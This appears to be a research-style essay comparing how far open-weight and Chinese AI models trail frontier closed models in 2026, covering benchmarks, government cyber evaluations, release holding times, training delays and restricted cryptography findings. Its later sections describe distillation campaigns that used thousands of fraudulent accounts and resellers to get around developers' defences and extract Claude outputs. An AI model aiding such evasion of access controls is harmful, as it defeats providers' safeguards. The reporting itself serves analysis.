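DeepSeek's claim holds up in mathematics and science. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on only three tests, and DeepSeek's report included none of them.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much those three tests count. CAISI gives each field equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test each represent a whole field, while the three mathematics tests share one. If these nine were the only tests, equal field weights would give the three on which V4 Pro did worst half of the total. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a simple average of all nine scores, and 7.7 points behind when the fields are weighted equally. These averages are only a rough check, because CAISI fits an ability score to 16 benchmarks instead of averaging percentages. scaling01 objects to hand-picked weights in the Artificial Analysis index, and the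 same objection applies here. But counting every test equally would also be a choice, and a worse one here, because all the leading models score above 90% in mathematics, so those tests barely distinguish them.

CAISI, a US government agency, says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and selected none on the basis of results. That rules out picking tests after seeing a Chinese model do badly on them, but it doesn't show that the set represents the work people want models to do.

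CAISI's tests also changed soon afterwards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) lists no abstract-reasoning test and adds a second cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they had in common. GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth, where V4 Pro's score was partly an estimate. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, released that December. Matching each model with a single "most similar" American model is therefore a coarse way to measure the lag, since it put two similar models four months apart.

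CAISI's estimate of eight months is also closer to Epoch AI's four than it looks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, describe the average gap in points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. CAISI's comparison implies the same gap, because CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the strongest model it had tested. The two organisations seem to have found similar differences in ability, and Epoch AI's estimate is lower partly because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up.

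### Public and private benchmarks

The threshold-clock analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated, from about 110 measurements, that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag on both was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the similar pattern is some evidence that both measure something real.

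One explanation is that open-weight developers train towards public tests. They may fail to remove the test questions from their training data, or they may keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known benchmarks rise. CAISI's two software tests allow a fairly direct comparison, because one is public and the other private. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four or five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test, but 16 and 18 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are both newer than Opus 4.6.

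However, the two software tests also involve different kinds of work, as do the 17 benchmarks. Most of the public ones are exam-style questions or short programming problems. The private ones include research-level mathematics, long software tasks and all three of the tests that the analysis classed as reasoning. Open-weight models can trail badly even on a public test if the task is hard enough. In late 2025, NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly ahead on one of two mathematics tests. But on Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. The type of task probably explains a good part of the difference between public and private results.

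Faulty hosting could also make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's model through another company that promises not to store the data, instead of using the developer's own service. These hosts sometimes introduce errors that are hard to detect and slightly lower the model's scores. But CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing published results for both models. It still found a large gap on PortBench, so faulty hosting can't be the main explanation for that gap.

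Smaller details of the set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

Some closed developers have had access to supposedly private test material. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC puzzles have passed through the developers' own services during testing. If this helped closed models reach a given score early, the lag measured on these tests is too long. The lag measured on public benchmarks may be too short, because only three of the nine use scores from a single independent tester for all the models. The scores for the other six include developers' own results or outside submissions, often with different settings.

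Training towards public tests and the difference in tasks seem the most important of these explanations. The other problems are reasons to treat ten months as a high estimate of the lag in general capability, but they don't make the lag measured on public tests more trustworthy.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced Kimi K3 as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline was based largely on users' votes on Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites.

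Moonshot itself claimed less. In a passage quoted by Clark, in *Import AI 465*, the company said that its model still trailed those two overall. Depending on the measure, Kimi K3 was level with the frontier or more than seven months behind it:

| Measure | Result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, website building | First place | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third place | 1.2–1.6 (trend lines: 2.9) |
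| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Matched 95 days earlier, by Raschka's count | 3.1 |
| Preliminary ECI score | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 (trend lines: 6.1) |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | Late December 2026 to March 2027 | 8.6–11 (forward-looking) |

The Progress Index lag ends on the day Moonshot published the weights, while the other lags in the table end on the day of the announcement. The exception is the forecast, which starts from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

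Kimi K3 did best on the kinds of tasks Moonshot chose to report. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in the announcement, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. The Intelligence Index also gives most of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which helps explain the short lag there. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was weak.

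The same split appears for open-weight models in general. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a June 2026 post, plotted their lag on the ECI and compared the result with someone else's graph based on the Intelligence Index. The two curves differed visibly, and the lag fell sharply towards the end of the Intelligence Index graph.

Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that harmed its ability on other tasks. Its result on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks with unpublished questions, is evidence against that. Kimi K3 had the second-highest score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a few days later that it took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5. It also wrote almost three times as much text per task as Kimi K2.6. Tests that score only the final result don't measure these differences.

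Epoch AI's September data left Kimi K3's ECI range unchanged, but the forecast lags for matching Mythos Preview may be too long. scaling01's trend lines reached Mythos Preview's estimated level on 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai, ahead of the March 2027 date for Chinese developers as a group. Those dates were still in the future in early December, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, where the first closed model to match it was Fable 5.1. scaling01 put Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. If the two indices agree at this level, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview about seven months after its announcement, rather than the forecast 8.6 to 11 months.

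The same model does less well on the Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Mozilla had found a gap of only three points on 1 September, before the autumn releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have studied the open-weight lag most closely in cybersecurity, where it gives defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and its estimate is one of several:

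| Source | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with earlier Opus models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to problems for experts. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which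 was released almost seven months before it.

This supports the idea that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it lost track of the task.

The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 looks like real progress, since AISI used tasks that allow comparison with earlier models. Open-weight models may have been slightly better than these figures suggest, because AISI did not optimize its set-up for them. But the comparison models came out no later than February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the 4–7 month figure cannot be used to predict how quickly open-weight models will match those.

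The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers the Lyptus study, which measured the length of 291 tasks by how long each would take a human. The tasks models could complete had doubled in length every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of 5.7 months means that closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as open models could. The limit on how much text a model may produce made an even bigger difference. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress, so two testers using different limits could easily disagree by more than the whole lag.

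Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leaders. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On a separate test with 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of breach, which the strongest models achieved in 20 tasks on average. The assessment gives no lag in months, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it comes from that one test.

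The choice of test matters within cybersecurity too. In August, Z.ai published its own results for GLM-5.3, which eWeek reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On the harder task of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, combined several cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Z.ai had not caught up, though the first test alone would suggest it had.

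Developers can also choose to limit their models' cyber skills. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, against 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, so a lag calculated from the lower score would partly measure that decision. Closed developers' choices may also have lowered Kimi K3's cyber scores. *On Kimi K3* discusses the possibility that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Claude models, which refuse many cyber requests and so would have taught it little about the subject. Weaker reasoning on complex problems would also explain the low scores.

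AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' additional safeguards for the Kimi K3 assessment. The public versions of those models block many requests like those in the tests, but Kimi K3 attempted the tasks despite its own safeguards. For someone with harmful aims, the practical difference between open-weight and closed models may therefore be smaller than the measured lag.

### Tests and real work

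Evidence about ordinary work is much scarcer and consists mostly of individual judgements. *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind overall and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, who found Kimi K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026 for coding with agents, which would put it roughly four to six months behind. Ball had used the model only a little and worked for a competitor, but his estimate agrees well with the ECI.

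The lag in real work could be longer than even private tests show. Benchmark designers prefer tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers train on similar tasks because they are easy to score. Large developers of closed models also have more business customers, whose feedback helps them improve at work that no benchmark covers. scaling01 adds that most comparisons ignore how efficiently a model reasons and how much it costs to serve. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has reliably estimated how many months longer the lag would be.

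People also have reasons to choose a less capable model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because they could run it quickly on their own computers and nobody could change it without their knowledge. Another reason is price, since customers gain nothing from a closed model's extra ability if a cheaper model always solves their tasks. For tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, UK AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 with Opus and $6.12 with GLM, at the developers' advertised prices. With Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28.

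## What comparisons of public models miss

All of these lags run from one release date to another, but a developer may use a model for months before releasing it. The time between a model's completion and its release is its holding time. Developers use this time to test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and prepare to serve it to customers. Sometimes they are waiting for a good moment to launch.

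### Correcting a lag for holding time

Suppose a leader finishes a model, holds it for a while and releases it, and a follower later does the same with an equally good one. The public lag is the time between the two releases, while the true lag is the time between the two completions:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the public lag is 120 days, and the leader held its model for 100 days before release and the follower for 30, the true lag is 190 days. If those times were swapped, the true lag would be 50 days.

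The most extreme case is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training 218 days before release, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic matched it with Claude 3 Opus, released 352 days after GPT-4 and so 570 days after OpenAI finished training. If Anthropic finished training Claude 3 Opus 60 days before releasing it, which is only a guess, the true lag was 510 days, or almost 17 months, while the public lag was less than 12. The true lag was shorter than the public one only if Anthropic held its model for more than 218 days, which seems unlikely.

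Few holding times are known this well, and even this one comes without a source. The table shows how firm the dates are.

| Model | Held from | Held until | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 8 August 2022 | 14 March 2023, release | 218 | Release date documented; start inferred from SemiAnalysis's unsourced figure |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | 7 April 2026, limited launch | 42 | Both dates documented; completion date unknown |
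| Mythos Preview, up to the related Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, general release | 105 | Both dates documented, but for different models |
| The same | Mid-February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 114 | Start assumed by SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek-R1 | December 2024 or earlier | 20 January 2025, release | At least 20 | Inferred from DeepSeek's use of an early version |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 or earlier | 4 November 2026, weights published | At least 4 | Inferred from its launch in October |

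The date of 24 February comes from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. scaling01, who cites it, warns that the version Anthropic's staff first used may not be the one the company later announced. "Completion" is also a loose term, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run. A fair comparison needs the same starting point for both companies, such as the first day of staff use, but developers rarely publish such dates.

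The last two rows of the table show why the correction can also shorten a lag. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, but DeepSeek had held R1 for at least 20 days before releasing it. If OpenAI had held o1-preview for only ten days, the true lag would be 120 days or less. A lag can also be overstated if it is measured to the day the weights were published and the model launched earlier. Raschka's lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro ends on the day Moonshot published the weights, but Moonshot had launched the model in October, so Moonshot had reached that level at least four days sooner.

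The leader's side of the same comparison rests only on a conjecture by scaling01, who presumed in mid-July that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. The model came out at the start of September, so if scaling01 was right, Anthropic held it for at least six weeks before release. Moonshot's true lag was then longer than 64 days, unless Moonshot held its own model for at least as long.

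American companies probably hold their models longer before release, on average. scaling01 thinks their more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the measured gap with China. SemiAnalysis considers whether these holds explain why open-weight developers seem to be catching up faster. It answers that long holds are not new, since GPT-4's was about twice as long as the one it assumes for Mythos. That is a reasonable reply, but it relies on only two models. SemiAnalysis also starts its latest era with Claude Opus 4.5 and gives no holding time for that model.

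### Who was ahead in the spring of 2026

On Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI held first place from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026. For the last three and a half months of that period, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161 (90% range 158 to 166). That is five or six points above GPT-5.3 Codex, the leading public model when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, or almost five months of progress at the frontier's usual speed.

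Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead that spring, because OpenAI had unreleased models as well. It released GPT-5.4 Pro in early March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. GPT-5.5 Pro scored within a point of Fable 5, which scaling01 puts just below Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro for more than about two months before releasing it, it had a comparable model before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview.

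Unreleased models also complicate comparisons between American and Chinese developers, but the correction formula doesn't help there. It applies to models of equal ability, and the models American companies were holding back in mid-2026 were much more capable than any Chinese model. Such a model shows up only in the score gap, and only once outsiders can test it.

In July, scaling01 suspected that much of Kimi K3's apparent success came from OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their best models, because the law on releasing models with strong cyber or weapons-related abilities was uncertain. If so, Chinese developers had caught up with a generation of models that the American companies had already surpassed. The September releases fit that account fairly well. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind. Within days, Epoch AI had scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, almost nine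 points above Kimi K3, although the two scores come from different fits and the gap could be off by a couple of points.

### Project Glasswing

Developers can use a model during its holding time and choose who else may use it. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as part of Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in software. General customers waited another 63 days for Fable 5.

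The partners gained time to search for flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. An attacker with the same model can find the same flaws, so searching first helps the defender if someone can write the repairs and users install them before attackers get such a tool. Anthropic could use a stronger model in its own work from six weeks before the announcement, but it gave up two months of general sales. Governments got a warning of the coming jump in cyber ability.

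Anthropic's head start was much shorter over OpenAI than over developers of open-weight models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the end of April, no more than 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI put the two models' cyber abilities in the same class. That left very little time to repair widely used software. However, safeguards on public closed models kept attackers from simply switching to GPT-5.5. The first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview in general ability arrived about seven months after the announcement.

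These dates depend on scaling01's central estimate for Mythos Preview being about right. If the model's true score was near 166, the top of the range, no public model matched it until September, and the partners' head start over OpenAI's customers was about five months.

### The restricted cryptography findings

The other main case of exclusive access in 2026 involved knowledge that the developers gained with unreleased models. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods used to secure the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding how and exactly when they made them. They do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

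The government had known for some time that something like this was possible. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

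The state therefore gained months of private warning and a say in what the public would learn. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the accompanying guidance, which tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but does not describe any of them as broken. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged that week while shares in security firms soared.

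OpenAI and Anthropic got a chance to protect themselves early. They had planned to move their systems to the new methods over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The US government's existing deadlines, which President Trump set in June, are 2030 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

Both companies found weaknesses within what they call "recent months", so neither was alone in having this ability for long. These findings are some of the best evidence available that the two were close in unreleased models as well as public ones. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and without the dates outsiders cannot tell who was first or by how much. There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has made similar discoveries, though one that had might well keep them secret.

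Whether others will soon make the same discoveries is central to the dispute over the requested pause. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The companies replied, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' separate discoveries partly support this argument, because they suggest that anyone with a good enough model could find the weaknesses. But both companies are at the frontier and have enormous computing power, so their success is weaker evidence of what a laboratory six months behind, with far fewer chips, could do.

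Six months would still matter. A developer that far behind the models in use at the start of December would reach the same level by early June 2027, before OpenAI and Anthropic are due to finish their migration and years before the government's deadlines. Moving to new methods also doesn't protect messages already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, so a secret way of breaking the old methods would keep some of its value even after everyone stopped using them.

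Anthropic handled a related discovery differently, publishing it on 30 November. The discovery, also made with unreleased models, was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic first shared the work with outside cryptographers and the government. The attack currently has no practical use, and the NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Other developers can study and build on this work, whereas they know little more about the restricted findings than that weaknesses exist.

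Governments may also directly affect how long developers hold models before release. A repost of VandeHei's article by interstice (2026) highlights a claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is common, some gaps between public models reflect government decisions as well as developers' abilities.

### Giving up part of a lead

A leader can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if necessary. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment,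 meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He explained, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The public record supports the comparison with American rivals. Since GPT-4, another company has typically matched the leading model after about 90 days, so a six-week delay could use up almost half of a typical lead.

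How much Anthropic loses depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of safety problems, which would reduce Anthropic's loss. Another asked whether the delay was real or just the normal gap between pretraining runs, when a company works on the later stages of training. Outsiders can't check this from release dates, but the external evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company, with access similar to an employee's, might be able to.

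Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he gives no figure. He believes a company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it is ahead, which gives him a reason not to give up too much.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training slows Anthropic's progress, but pausing releases only means that it holds finished models for longer. If the pause lasts, public rankings will increasingly understate how capable Anthropic's best models are, and a rival could rank first without having the best model.

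### How a six-week delay could cost three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's training delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The main reason is that Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas, improving training methods and working with existing models. They lose only the extra research they would have done with the new model during the six-week wait.

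A calculation much cruder than the project's own model shows how small that loss can be. Suppose Anthropic's research would go 6% faster with the new model than with its present ones. The 42 days' work that staff do during the six-week delay would then have taken 42/1.06, or 39.6 days, with the new model, so they lose 2.4 days. The 6% is an assumption chosen to give a result close to the published estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the loss from the same delay would be 21 days.

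The real loss could be smaller still, because a run that starts in January can use what the researchers learned in November and December. It could be larger if much of the research can't proceed without the new model.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Each wait delays the next model, which then has its own wait, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much both lengths of wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

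| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

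By these estimates, a two-week wait that Anthropic kept up throughout would have a far larger effect than a single six-week delay. Gould and Bostock point out that the effect is still limited, because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six-week delay. Amodei was comparing it with the gap between companies, and Anthropic's next model may well be finished six weeks later than it would have been. Lifland was estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on the whole course of research. If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is roughly correct, Anthropic has lost very little of its lead in research, even though it has risked a good part of its lead in models.

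It also means the delay gives the world very little extra time. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

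## How followers catch up and what slows them

How much a leader loses by slowing down depends on where its followers' progress comes from. Followers advance partly through their own chips, researchers and data, and partly by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and training on its models' answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether learning from the leaders in these ways can make up for having a tenth of their computing power, as many Chinese and open-weight developers roughly do. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of these developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

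### Published methods and known results

Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others can learn a lot from that alone and are willing to put serious effort into it. OpenAI kept its method for reasoning models private, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some of them used several times less compute. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

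A published method, such as DeepSeek's for R1, makes the work even easier, but copying takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months for a training run. That would account for at least half of the four to six months that open-weight models trailed by in early 2026.

MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish everything. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

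### Researchers who change employer

Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral AI. There is little evidence on how much this helps followers, and higher pay draws researchers toward the leading companies instead. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for purchasing power, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may do more to keep the leading American companies close to one another than to help Chinese developers catch up.

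### Training methods that need less computing power

Developers find better algorithms and better data every year, so it gets cheaper to reach any given level of ability. A simple formula gives an idea of how far this could take a follower. Suppose a leader trains a model, and a follower can afford only 1/R as much compute. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, an equally good model needs g^t times less compute after t years. The follower can afford it once g^t equals R, so the wait in years is:

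t = ln(R) / ln(g)

If R is 10 and g is 3, the follower waits 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years. The threefold rate is an assumption. Amodei's guess of fourfold would make the wait 1.7 years, and his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold would make it 4.4 years.

Real followers have been much faster. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models with similar ECI scores, using Epoch AI's estimates of how many operations it took to train each model.

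| | GPT-5, then Kimi K2.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's training compute | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Follower's training compute | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Ratio (R) | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| ECI scores | 150.0 and 148.2 | 142.0 and 142.2 |
| Wait if g = 3 | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Actual time between releases | 173 days | 93 days |
| Value of g needed to explain it | About 170 | About 4,000 |

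Nobody thinks that efficiency improves 170-fold a year, let alone 4,000-fold. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but a threefold annual rate could explain Kimi K2.5 only if that figure were almost seven times too high. Kimi K2.5 was also still 1.8 points behind, a gap the frontier usually covers in about six weeks. Adding those weeks lowers the required rate to about 60-fold a year, which is still far too high. Epoch AI is more confident about the compute figures for the second pair.

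So the formula must leave out a lot. It assumes steady progress, but reasoning methods brought a sudden jump that followers could also make. It also assumes that the follower's compute never grows. If that compute tripled every year too, the wait in the first example would halve to about one year. The leader may also have wasted compute, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4, and the follower may have tuned its model to the benchmarks in the index.

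A developer can improve its models with almost no extra training compute, as DeepSeek did in 2025. Its V3.2, released that December, scores 4.3 ECI points higher than R1-0528, released six months earlier, although Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took only 5% more compute. That is about eight points a year, more than half the frontier's rate. But some of the gain may have come from other companies' models, which the formula also leaves out.

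### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they detected

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about followers who distill a competitor's model, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build rival systems.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting around its defences. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

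| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces examples for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

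Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic competes with all three developers. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

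The US government has made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about foreign distillation campaigns (ASIS International, *Distillation AI Systems*). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

### Replies to the accusations

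华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report, includes a joking reply to Kratsios from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia said that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. But scaling01 puts the interval at 37 days, counting from Fable 5's release on 9 June.

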